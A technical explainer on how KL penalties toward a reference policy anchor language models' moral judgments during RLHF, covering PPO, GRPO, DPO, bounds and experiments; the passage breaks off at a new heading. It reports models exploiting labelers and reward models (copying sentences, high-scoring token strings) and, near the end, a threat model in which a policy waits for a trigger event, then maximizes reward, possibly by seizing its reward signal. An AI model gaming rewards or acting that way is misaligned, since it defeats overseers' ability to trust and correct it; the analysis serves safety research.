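# KL regularization toward a reference policy as an anchor for AI moral judgments

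## How the penalty works and why it is used in moral fine-tuning

KL regularization keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself during further training. The developer rewards the model for good responses and subtracts a penalty that grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's output distribution and the earlier model's. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The technique was a standard part of training chat assistants before anyone asked how it affects a model's moral views. Developers use it in moral fine-tuning because it might keep those views from drifting.

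Suppose a developer asks a model a hundred times whether it is permissible to break a promise to help a stranger, and 95 answers say it is and five say it is not. A judge scores the answers, the developer retrains the model toward the higher scores, and the process repeats, perhaps with the retrained model as the judge. After several rounds, the split may be 60 to 40. Better moral reasoning could have caused that shift, but so could a quirk of the judge, such as a tendency to give high scores to answers that sound like strict rules. The penalty limits the shift in both cases because it does not depend on why the probabilities moved.

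### Policy, reference and reward

A policy here is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the usual training of a policy into three steps. First, the developer trains a model that can follow users' questions, mostly by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses. Second, the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's judgments how to score responses. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher scores.

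In the most common setup, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, the gap between two responses' reward scores corresponds to the probability that a labeler prefers one to the other. Labelers see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The developer then fits scores r₁ and r₂ so that the probability of a labeler preferring the first response is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. A score gap of 1 therefore means a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scored response, and a gap of 2.94 means a 95% chance.

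The reference policy is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the SFT model from which the last step starts. With these pieces the training objective is to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The expected reward is the average score of the responses that the policy writes to the training prompts. β, the penalty strength, sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs; developers choose it, mostly by trial. The divergence between two distributions P and Q is

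KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(policy ‖ reference) averages over what the policy writes, so it becomes large when the policy often writes things that the reference would rarely have written. KL(reference ‖ policy) averages over what the reference would write, so it becomes large when the policy has nearly stopped producing some of those responses. Lambert and *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) call KL(policy ‖ reference) "reverse", while some tutorials call it "forward", so it is safer to check the order of the arguments than to rely on the label.

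### Estimating the divergence from tokens

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the exact divergence between two language models is intractable. Computing it would require a sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from samples. The policy generates a response to a training prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The developer then runs the policy and the reference over the finished text and, for each token, subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's. The sum of these differences is a one-sample estimate of KL(policy ‖ reference), and the average over many responses converges on the true value for those prompts.

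In the promise case, suppose an answer contains the word "not" where the policy gives it a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.05. The word adds ln 10, about 2.3 nats, to the estimate. A later word to which the policy gives 0.5 and the reference 0.6 adds −0.18. Single estimates can be negative even though the divergence itself never is, and they vary a good deal from sample to sample.

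*DeepSeekMath* (2024) adopts a common remedy, replacing each token's log-difference with ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. This expression is never negative. The two words above would now add 1.40 and 0.02 nats. The average is still correct because ρ averages exactly 1 over tokens sampled from the policy, so ρ − 1 averages to zero and only the log-difference remains. If the tokens come from another source, the result no longer estimates the divergence in either direction, according to PyTorch's documentation for the estimator.

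Two features of this procedure matter for moral judgment: it estimates the KL divergence only on prompts in the training set, and it weights every token equally. A changed verdict therefore adds as much to the penalty as a changed turn of phrase if the reference policy assigns them equally low probabilities.

### The policy that the objective favours

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives a response the probability

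reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the average of ln(policy / reference) − reward / β, which the developer now wants to make small. That quantity equals the KL divergence from the policy to the distribution just given, minus ln Z. Since Z does not depend on the policy, and since a divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments coincide, the best policy is that distribution.

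For the promise question, we can assume for simplicity that the score depends only on the verdict, meaning the moral conclusion an answer reaches. If the reference gives "permissible" a probability of 95% and "not permissible" 5%, the odds of "not permissible" against "permissible" start at 1 to 19. Training multiplies these odds by exp(advantage / β), where the advantage is the extra reward for "not permissible". The two verdicts become equally likely when this factor equals 19, which requires an advantage of β × ln 19, or about 2.94β. An advantage of β raises the probability of "not permissible" to only 12.5%, while 2β raises it to 28% and 5β to 89%.

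On the Bradley-Terry scale, with β = 1, the rare verdict reaches 50% only if the judges prefer it 95% of the time. With β = 0.1, a preference of 57% is enough. The penalty can therefore be a firm anchor or a very loose one, depending on both β and the scale of the scores.

The best policy depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that changing the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change it. For example, the best policy stays the same if a judge lowers the score of every answer to a question about promise-breaking by the same amount.

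### Where the reference enters in PPO, GRPO and DPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) for tasks such as simulated robotics and Atari games. PPO samples from the current policy and then improves it in small steps, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive for larger ones. When developers apply PPO to language models, they subtract β times the log-difference between the current policy and the reference from the reward at each token.

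*DeepSeekMath* uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces each according to how its score compares with the group's average. GRPO therefore doesn't need the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. It adds the KL penalty toward the reference policy as a separate term in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The loss depends on how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, with both changes measured relative to the reference policy.

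PPO's clipping measures each update against the policy just before that update, so it does not anchor the model to its starting point. The original method of Schulman and colleagues has no frozen reference, and the KL variant they tested also compares the new policy with the previous one, as KL(old ‖ new). Many small updates can therefore move a model far from where it started, and only the added reference term penalizes that distance.

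The placement of the KL term has side effects. In PPO, the penalty accumulates over the tokens of a response, so a long answer can incur a larger penalty than a short one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives this as a reason why PPO may limit response length. If a model reasons at length before reaching a moral verdict, the penalty would put pressure on its reasoning as well as its conclusion. In GRPO, the estimator has the correct average value for KL(policy ‖ reference), but training uses the estimator's gradient. Differentiating the estimator token by token on fresh samples gives, on average, the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy). The gradients of the two divergences are nearly equal while the models are close, but differ more as the models move apart.

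Some developers leave out the reference policy. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) drops the KL term from GRPO to allow more exploration, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to save memory. But according to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used a KL penalty as of 2026.

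### Origins

The idea of maximizing a reward while penalizing divergence from a prior policy comes from control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to the fine-tuning of generative networks, which they used to produce melodies and drug-like molecules. They trained a network on existing examples, kept a fixed copy, and then trained a second network to maximize a hand-written reward minus the second network's KL divergence from the copy. For melodies, the reward encoded rules of music theory. They reasoned that hand-written rewards are incomplete and data contain biases, so each should correct the other. Later accounts have tended to omit the point about biased data, although it matters a good deal for moral questions, where the reference model may itself be wrong.

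Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to the pretrained 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and replaced the hand-written reward with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They gave three purposes for the KL term. It keeps some variety in the outputs, and it stops the policy from moving beyond the range of text on which the reward model is valid. It also helped define the task in their style tasks, where labelers judged only style and the reference policy supplied coherence and relevance.

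Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) gave the penalty a Bayesian interpretation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that a policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. This is a serious defect for contested moral questions, because a judge that scores one verdict slightly above the other would drive the model to give that verdict every time. With the penalty, the best policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, where the reference is the prior, exp(reward / β) is the evidence, and training approximates the update.

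The analogy has limits. Korbak and colleagues concede that it does not explain some regularities in training, such as the roughly linear growth of reward with the square root of the divergence, and that it offers little guidance on choosing settings like β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the result as only suggestive of what happens in practice. The analogy also needs care in moral fine-tuning, because the reference's 95% measures how often a model writes a certain kind of answer, while a prior ordinarily measures how credible a claim is. That frequency may reflect the model's training text or the habits of whoever wrote the SFT examples, and it represents a degree of moral confidence only if someone chooses to interpret it that way.

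### Why a loop of moral judgments seems to need an anchor

The case for an anchor in repeated moral training rests mainly on the second of Ziegler and colleagues' purposes. A reward model learns from judgments on the responses of an earlier policy. As the policy moves, it produces responses unlike those the judges saw, and the scores become less trustworthy just as training relies on them more. Ziegler and colleagues partly addressed this in their online runs by collecting fresh human labels and retraining the reward model 19 times as the policy changed. They worked on sentiment, description and summaries, so the argument is extended to moral questions without a direct test.

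The worry is greater when the model supplies the judgments itself. Suppose that, as judge, it slightly overrates answers that forbid breaking the promise. Training makes such answers more common, and the retrained model may score them even more highly in the next round. In arithmetic, an answer key would expose this drift, but the promise question has no answer key that everyone accepts. A frozen reference is the only part of the loop that these errors cannot change, as long as the developer does not replace it with the latest model between rounds.

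Some anchor therefore looks necessary, but a KL penalty may not be sufficient. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization models with a KL penalty and fresh human labels, and the models still learned to exploit the labelers. The version with the most labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. A moral judge with a similar shortcut, such as rewarding any answer that cites a principle, could shape a policy in the same way despite the penalty.

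In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues tuned β to reach a divergence of 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for vivid ones, in passages of only 24 tokens. Moving the promise verdict from a 95–5 split to an even one, with the wording of each kind of answer unchanged, produces a divergence of 0.83 nats. Making the rare verdict certain produces 3.0. A penalty loose enough to allow a change of tone on the scale of those experiments would therefore leave ample room for the model to reverse its moral conclusion.

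## What the mathematics guarantees about common and rare verdicts

In the promise example, moving the rare verdict from 5% to an even split requires a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, and making it certain requires 3.0. Both figures come from a general bound on the minimum divergence needed to change the probability of any kind of response. A small divergence rules out large shifts between common verdicts, but a minority view can still disappear, and the verdict on a question that rarely comes up can still reverse completely.

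### The price of making a rare response common

Sort all possible responses to a prompt into two groups, those that reach a certain verdict and those that do not. The reference gives the first group a total probability of q, and the trained policy gives it p. According to the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, discarding detail can never increase the divergence between two distributions. Here the discarded detail is everything about a response except its group, so

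KL(policy ‖ reference) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The two sides are equal when training changes the total probability of each group but not the relative probabilities within it. The right-hand side is therefore the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy with which any training method can move the verdict's probability from q to p.

The minimum KL divergence needed to make a rare response common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Raising a response's probability from one in a thousand to one half requires at least 2.8 nats, and raising it from one in a million requires at least 6.2. Both are below the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a change of tone. A model could thus begin to endorse something that its earlier version almost never endorsed without its divergence looking unusual.

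A small divergence limits absolute changes in probability but allows large relative changes for rare responses. The total probability of any group of responses can change by at most the square root of half the divergence (Pinsker's inequality). If the divergence on a prompt is 0.02 nats, a verdict's probability can change by at most 10 percentage points. But the same divergence is enough to raise a one-in-a-million response to about 2.9 in a thousand, roughly 2,900 times its original probability.

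If the reference gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the response stays at zero, because any positive p would make the penalty infinite. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but very low probabilities have a similar effect because the policy learns from the responses it samples, and it will hardly ever sample a one-in-a-million verdict. The bound therefore gives the penalty for a change but not the chance that training will find it. *SAGE* (2026), which deals with problems whose answers a program can check, attributes part of the difficulty to the best policy itself, which still suppresses solutions that the reference seldom writes.

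Rare responses matter most when a judge can give them enormous scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered a policy that copies the reference most of the time and produces one very improbable response a small fraction α of the time. The divergence is then roughly α ln(α/q), where q is the response's probability under the reference. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds less than 0.007 nats to the divergence, and if the judge mistakenly scores that response 1,000 points above the usual answer, the average reward rises by about 1.

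Kwa and colleagues prove that this trick has no limit when the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence, while their answers are no better than the reference's by the standard the scores were meant to measure. With light-tailed scores, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token strings that one of the models would score too highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have diverged from the reference by 13.35 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. Heavy tails require unbounded scores, so this failure cannot occur with a moral judge that marks answers from 1 to 10.

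### Changes of verdict and changes of wording

The bound concerns verdicts alone, but the penalty covers the whole text. If every response reaches exactly one verdict, the total divergence splits into two parts:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = divergence between the verdict shares + average divergence in wording within each verdict.

The average in the second part is weighted by the policy's own verdict shares. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves this identity for any two non-overlapping groups of outputs.

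Suppose the reference policy gives the verdict "not permissible" 20% of the time, and training makes the policy give it every time, with the same arguments the reference would have used for that verdict. The KL divergence from the reference is then ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. If the model states its verdict in the first word, all of the divergence falls on that word. If it reasons first, the divergence is spread over the words that lead to the verdict, but the total is the same. If training instead leaves the verdicts alone and changes the style of a 200-token answer, at 0.1 nats per token, the divergence is 20 nats, more than twelve times as much as for the reversed verdict. A developer can therefore learn very little from the size of the divergence alone about whether the model's moral views have changed.

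This difference in KL penalty can also lead training to change the verdict rather than the reasoning. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies models that learn without an answer key and are rewarded for giving the answer that most of their samples agree on. Such a model can raise agreement by reasoning better or by giving the same final answer regardless of its reasoning. The paper contains a proof that enforcing agreement by degrading the reasoning incurs a KL penalty that grows with the length of the reasoning, provided that a constant fraction of the tokens change. Changing only the short final answer avoids that penalty. The proposed remedy is to remove the final answer from both the reward signal and the KL term, so that the model can earn reward only through its reasoning. Training a model on moral questions with its own majority verdict as the label would allow the same shortcut,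 although the proof does not concern moral questions.

The wording term is weighted by how often the policy itself gives each verdict, so changes in the wording of rare verdicts barely affect the penalty. If the policy answers "not permissible" 1% of the time, a change of 10 nats in how it argues for that verdict adds only 0.1 nats to the total. The model could come to defend its minority position on quite different grounds, perhaps objectionable ones, with almost no increase in the penalty.

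Developers can measure the two parts separately. They can sample answers from the policy and the reference, classify each by verdict, and compute the divergence between their verdict shares. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did something similar for models that may decline to answer. At each checkpoint, they separated the divergence in the decision to answer from the divergence in the content. Doing this for moral questions would require a reliable way to classify verdicts, which is harder when answers hedge.

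### Dropping a minority verdict

On a contested question, a model that gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time still conveys that there is disagreement. If training removes the minority verdict entirely, the usual penalty, KL(policy ‖ reference), adds only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, roughly as much as it adds for rewording one token in the example above. This penalty is averaged over the policy's own samples, and none of them now contain the minority verdict. With the arguments swapped, KL(reference ‖ policy) contains the term 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite.

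The best policy always retains some of the minority verdict, even though dropping it entirely would add little to the total penalty. As the verdict's share approaches zero, the reduction in penalty per unit of share restored grows without limit. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the general result that if the reference gives every option a positive probability, so does the best penalized policy. The paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse, but a positive probability may be far too small to matter. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that with β = 0.001, a value they call common, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses that are equally likely under the reference makes the better-scored one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

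It might seem that developers should simply swap the arguments. Textbooks often describe minimizing KL(policy ‖ target) as "mode-seeking", because a simple distribution fitted this way tends to settle on one peak of the target, and minimizing KL(target ‖ policy) as "mass-covering", because the fitted distribution spreads over all the peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues show that these labels do not carry over to a reward with a KL penalty. With the swapped penalty KL(reference ‖ policy), the best policy gives each response the probability

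β × reference probability / (Λ − reward),

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the 90–10 question, with β = 0.1 and a judge that scores the majority verdict one point higher, this formula leaves the minority verdict with about 0.9%. The usual penalty leaves it with about five in a million. The swapped order preserves far more, but both policies have lost most of the original disagreement. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on β, the reward gap and the reference's probabilities, and less on the order of the arguments.

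If the judge scores two verdicts equally, the best policy keeps them in exactly the reference's proportions, whatever the value of β and for either order of the arguments in the KL divergence. This is the strongest guarantee the penalty offers for moral disagreement, but it requires the scores to be exactly equal. At a low β, even a slight difference in scores can overwhelm the reference's proportions.

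GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a way to keep several good answers. It raises the reward of each less common but good enough response by β times the log of how many times rarer it is than the most common good one. With β = 0.1, the 10% verdict would receive a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, about 0.22 points, and the best policy would give both verdicts equally often. This makes sense for two correct proofs but is less obviously right for morality, because treating two verdicts as equally good is itself a moral judgment, and someone would have to decide which verdicts are good enough.

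#### The 2026 analysis of forgetting

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan compare the two orders in a simple model of continued training. The outputs form two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread, one for old behavior and one for new. Forgetting can mean that the old cluster's share of outputs falls to zero or that the cluster moves.

They first consider imitating only new examples, which amounts to minimizing KL(new data ‖ model). Even if the model already represents both clusters perfectly, the best solution gives the old cluster no weight. Mixing old examples into the training data prevents this, and the old cluster's weight then settles at exactly the old examples' share of the data. They call this order "forward", but the first argument is the new data. The zero-weight result therefore applies to supervised fine-tuning without old examples, not to a penalty of the form KL(reference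 ‖ policy).

They then minimize KL(model ‖ target), where the target is a mixture that includes the old behavior. The best solution now keeps the old cluster at its intended share. The pressure to move an already correct old cluster shrinks roughly as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the clusters in standard deviations. This factor is about 0.14 when δ is 4 and 0.0003 when δ is 8, so training on clearly different new behavior barely disturbs the old.

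This result is encouraging for the usual penalty, but much depends on the target, because a reward can define one that contains very little of the old behavior. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show this with TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem. It strongly favors high-reward outputs and adds a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. Any positive penalty preserves some of the old behavior if the clusters do not overlap. If they do, a penalty below a certain strength lets the old share fall to zero, because restoring a little of it no longer reduces the penalty at an infinite rate. Hedged moral answers that fit either verdict might create this kind of overlap, although a pair of bell curves is a very rough picture of moral text.

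Training from samples can miss rare verdicts. A verdict that the policy gives 1% of the time is absent from about 53% of batches of 64 answers, and the updates from those batches don't account for it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan recommend mixing some old samples into every batch and reweighting them so that the objective stays the same. For a related method that samples from a frozen reference, they also show that training cannot restore a behavior the reference has lost, at least when the clusters do not overlap.

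#### Evidence from training on checkable problems

Experiments on the choice of penalty mostly use problems with right answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that KL(policy ‖ reference) worked better than KL(reference ‖ policy) for mathematics on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. The suggested reason is that the second penalty keeps outputs more varied than mathematical reasoning needs. That variety might be an advantage for contested moral questions.

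*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares both orders of the KL divergence, a symmetric variant, an entropy bonus and a new penalty that depends only on how probability is spread among the correct answers. Over five random seeds, the new penalty kept more of the reference's distinct correct answers while keeping accuracy high. The alternatives either lost accuracy or moved further from the reference's mix of correct answers. To use this method on moral questions, a developer would first have to specify which verdicts are correct, and the penalty would preserve variety only among those.

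A stronger penalty can also make a model less accurate. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyzes models that learn to find valid paths, and finds that the penalty stops an option's probability from becoming arbitrarily small but lowers accuracy on the training problems. The penalty helps when the starting model is already capable but can hinder learning when the starting model is weak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety, as Korbak and colleagues did, to the goal of maximizing average reward. The KL term only counteracts that loss, so the result depends on careful tuning. The paper instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

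Comparisons of the two orders also depend on the code. The mismatch in GRPO's gradient is one example, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a few loss functions that do not produce the intended gradient.

### Rare prompts in an average

Developers usually monitor the KL divergence averaged over prompts. If training raises the probability of a verdict from 1% under the reference to 100%, the divergence on that prompt is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If this happens on one prompt in 10,000 and the rest are unchanged, the average rises by 0.00046 nats, which sampling noise would easily hide. Yet those prompts might include all the questions about some unusual but serious matter, such as whether a doctor may deceive a dying patient.

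Relative to the reward, the penalty is as strong on rare prompts as on common ones. If a prompt makes up one part in 10,000 of the training set, its reward and its penalty are both multiplied by that fraction. The fraction cancels, so the best response to the prompt is the same as if it were the only one. Che and colleagues confirm this for a choice between two actions when the model can adjust its response to each prompt independently. The prompt's frequency does not appear in their solution.

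One problem arises when a KL budget caps the average across prompts. A cap of 0.01 nats would allow a change of 4.6 nats on one prompt in 460 if the others did not change. Ideal training under a cap still applies the same penalty per nat to every prompt, but the developer does not set that penalty directly. It falls when most prompts need little change, which allows larger changes on the rest.

Monitoring is also difficult because a steady average divergence can hide large local changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a related failure in which the reward improves, the divergence levels off and each output looks good by itself, but the range of outputs shrinks. Measures of individual quality miss this loss because it is visible only across many outputs. The paper is a case study and does not measure how often this happens. For moral training, the case suggests tracking verdict shares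 on a fixed set of important questions, including rare ones, as well as the average divergence.

The cancellation also fails for prompts outside the training set. Neither the reward nor the penalty applies to them, so the model's response depends on how changes from training on other prompts generalize.

### Why the pull fades near certainty

Training cannot adjust a real model's answer to each prompt independently, because all prompts share the same network. A change that raises reward on many questions can also shift the answers to others, and the anchor would then need to pull those answers back toward the reference policy. For a yes/no choice, the strength of that pull has a simple formula.

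Let the policy's probability of "permissible" be σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is the logit, another name for the log-odds. Let v₀ be the reference's logit. Che and colleagues differentiate the divergence and obtain

d KL(policy ‖ reference) / dv = σ′(v)(v − v₀).

The first factor, σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), is 0.25 at an even split and approaches zero as the probability of either verdict approaches 1. The second factor grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose v₀ = 3, so the reference gives "permissible" a probability of about 95%. At v = 0, an even split, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.75. At v = −6, the policy gives "permissible" a probability of only 0.25%. The policy's logit is then three times as far from the reference's as at v = 0, but the gradient's magnitude is about 0.02, more than thirty times smaller.

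This is because the penalty has a ceiling. In this example, it reaches only about 3.05 nats even when the policy is completely certain of "not permissible". At v = −6 the penalty is already close to that maximum, so lowering v further or raising it slightly barely changes it. By contrast, the gradient of the swapped divergence, KL(reference ‖ policy), is σ(v) − σ(v₀), which still has a size of 0.95 at v = −6.

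The reward's gradient contains the same factor σ′(v) as the anchor's, so the balance between them on an isolated prompt does not change, but both become very weak as the model nears certainty. If a faulty judge drives the model to near-certainty and the developer then corrects the judge, the corrected reward and the anchor may both push the model back, but only weakly at first.

A nearly certain reference can cause a different problem. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied robot control with a reference that imitates expert movements. In situations unlike those the experts had demonstrated, the reference became falsely certain, and the penalty grew so large that learning turned slow and unstable. Their policies draw continuous movements from a bell curve, and the pull toward the reference grows in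 inverse proportion to the reference's variance. When a policy chooses between verdicts instead, the penalty grows much more slowly. If the policy always gives a verdict that the reference gives once in a billion answers, the KL divergence is 20.7 nats.

#### Models that learned to decline every question

Che and colleagues tested the fading pull on models that could answer a factual question or decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining earned 0. An ideal agent would therefore answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5. They predicted that a trained model could instead end up declining every question.

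The proof requires that declining be a separate action, that answering every question lose points on average, and that the questions share a limited internal signal that controls whether the model answers. Losses on hard questions then make the model less likely to answer any question, including easy ones where answering would gain points. As the probability of answering nears zero, the gradients from the reward and the anchor shrink together. Declining everything also incurs only a finite KL penalty, so for typical values of β it can score better overall than the original model did.

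The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, in three runs with different random seeds. The first token decided whether the model answered or declined. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model retained the knowledge, since it was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced an answer.

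A control removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them, and the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. This supports the claim that losses on hard questions silenced the easy ones. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient measured zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version showed that the collapse can be temporary. The probability of answering fell within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more. It then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, to a median of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65.

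Che and colleagues avoided the collapse by having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, with more reward the closer that confidence came to the truth. After training, developers could withhold low-confidence answers. With this method, the share of questions that the 1.5B model answered after training rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

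The experiments used one model family, short factual questions and training sets built to meet the researchers' conditions. They did not test free-text refusals or moral questions. The closest moral case would be a judge that penalizes bad verdicts heavily and gives "I can't say" a neutral score. Under similar conditions, training on a few hard dilemmas could make a model stop judging easy cases too, and by then the anchor would barely pull it back.

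## Why the anchor weakens in unfamiliar situations

Developers usually train the reference policy to imitate examples from trusted people, and they expect a policy close to it to be close to those people too. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this fails in situations the examples do not cover. In those situations, a careful imitator has too little evidence to rule out acts that the people would never perform, so it must give them some probability. Reinforcement learning can then make those acts more likely.

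The argument is about agents in general, not moral judgment in particular. "Trusted" here means only that the people reliably avoid the specific outcomes the developer fears.

### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Suppose a doctor never lies to patients about a diagnosis, and a reference policy that imitates the doctor lies 1% of the time. KL(doctor ‖ reference) is only 0.01 nats. If a trained policy also lies 1% of the time, KL(policy ‖ reference) is zero. But KL(policy ‖ doctor) is infinite, because the policy sometimes lies and the doctor never does.

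KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third. Cohen and colleagues prove this with Bernoulli distributions, which describe a single yes/no outcome. In their example, the trusted person says yes with probability zero, while the reference and the policy both say yes with the same small positive probability. Both divergences from the reference can then be arbitrarily small while the divergence between policy and person stays infinite.

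Imitation training reduces KL(people ‖ reference), which barely increases when the reference gives a little probability to things people never do. The penalty in reinforcement learning limits KL(policy ‖ reference). Neither limits KL(policy ‖ people), the divergence the developer cares about.

### How a short program gets around the penalty

In the doctor example, the policy lies no more often than the reference. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns how much training can amplify unwanted behavior that remains in the reference, such as this lying. It assumes an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

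Each of these programs has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs, and from then on searches for actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. So data from before E can't favor one over the other. The twin is Δ bits longer, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. When E first occurs, the twins together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

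The reference then gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. It follows that

KL(reward-seeking policy ‖ reference) ≤ Δ × ln 2.

The published theorem divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying, so the stated bound is looser but still valid. With multiplication, adding 20 bits would give a bound of 13.9 nats. This equals ln(1/q), the KL divergence from the reference policy when a response with probability q = 2⁻²⁰ is made certain.

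Δ covers a description of the event, a description of the reward function, a number encoding the target reward, and a constant for the search code. None of these depends on how long the agent acts or how firmly the people would have refused to act that way. Δ can stay small even when the behavior is elaborate, because "find whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction.

Cohen and colleagues call the constant small but do not estimate it. If the search code took 300 bits, the bound would exceed 200 nats, far more than the budgets of 10 or 20 nats in their experiment. The theorem therefore shows that a fixed KL budget can allow a lifetime of behavior that the people would reject, but not that any particular budget in current use is too loose.

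A policy could also imitate the reference until a suitably simple new event occurs, then use its whole KL budget. Cohen and colleagues consider this dangerous because they expect near-maximal reward to be a bad sign in itself. If an agent could secure maximal reward permanently only by seizing control of its reward signal, there would be a short program for doing so.

They also analyze an alternative to KL divergence, a cap on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under that cap, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even if the reference perfectly copies the people it imitates. KL divergence at least keeps an outcome impossible if the reference gives it a probability of exactly zero, so they do not conclude that developers should replace it with just any other measure.

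### Why more examples barely help

More demonstrations make the reference a better imitation in familiar situations, but the amount of data does not appear in the bound. Data matters only because it leaves fewer simple events that the imitator has not yet seen. Once an event appears in the demonstrations, the twins whose predictions change after that event can be tested, and they can lose weight if they were wrong. The next opportunity for the anchor to weaken then requires an event that takes more bits to describe.

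Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows very slowly. The complexity of the simplest event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of elapsed time. The proof uses a simple kind of new event, the arrival of a particular moment. Most large numbers take many digits to write down, but some enormous ones, such as 10 to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions, so a moment with a short description always lies ahead, however much time has passed.

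A clock reading is a contrived trigger for a change in behavior, and a practical learner might well ignore it. Cohen and colleagues give the more ordinary example of self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still meet road conditions that no one recorded. Moral questions seem similar, because new technologies and institutions keep producing cases that can be described in a sentence but that no annotator has answered.

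### The teacher that stopped talking

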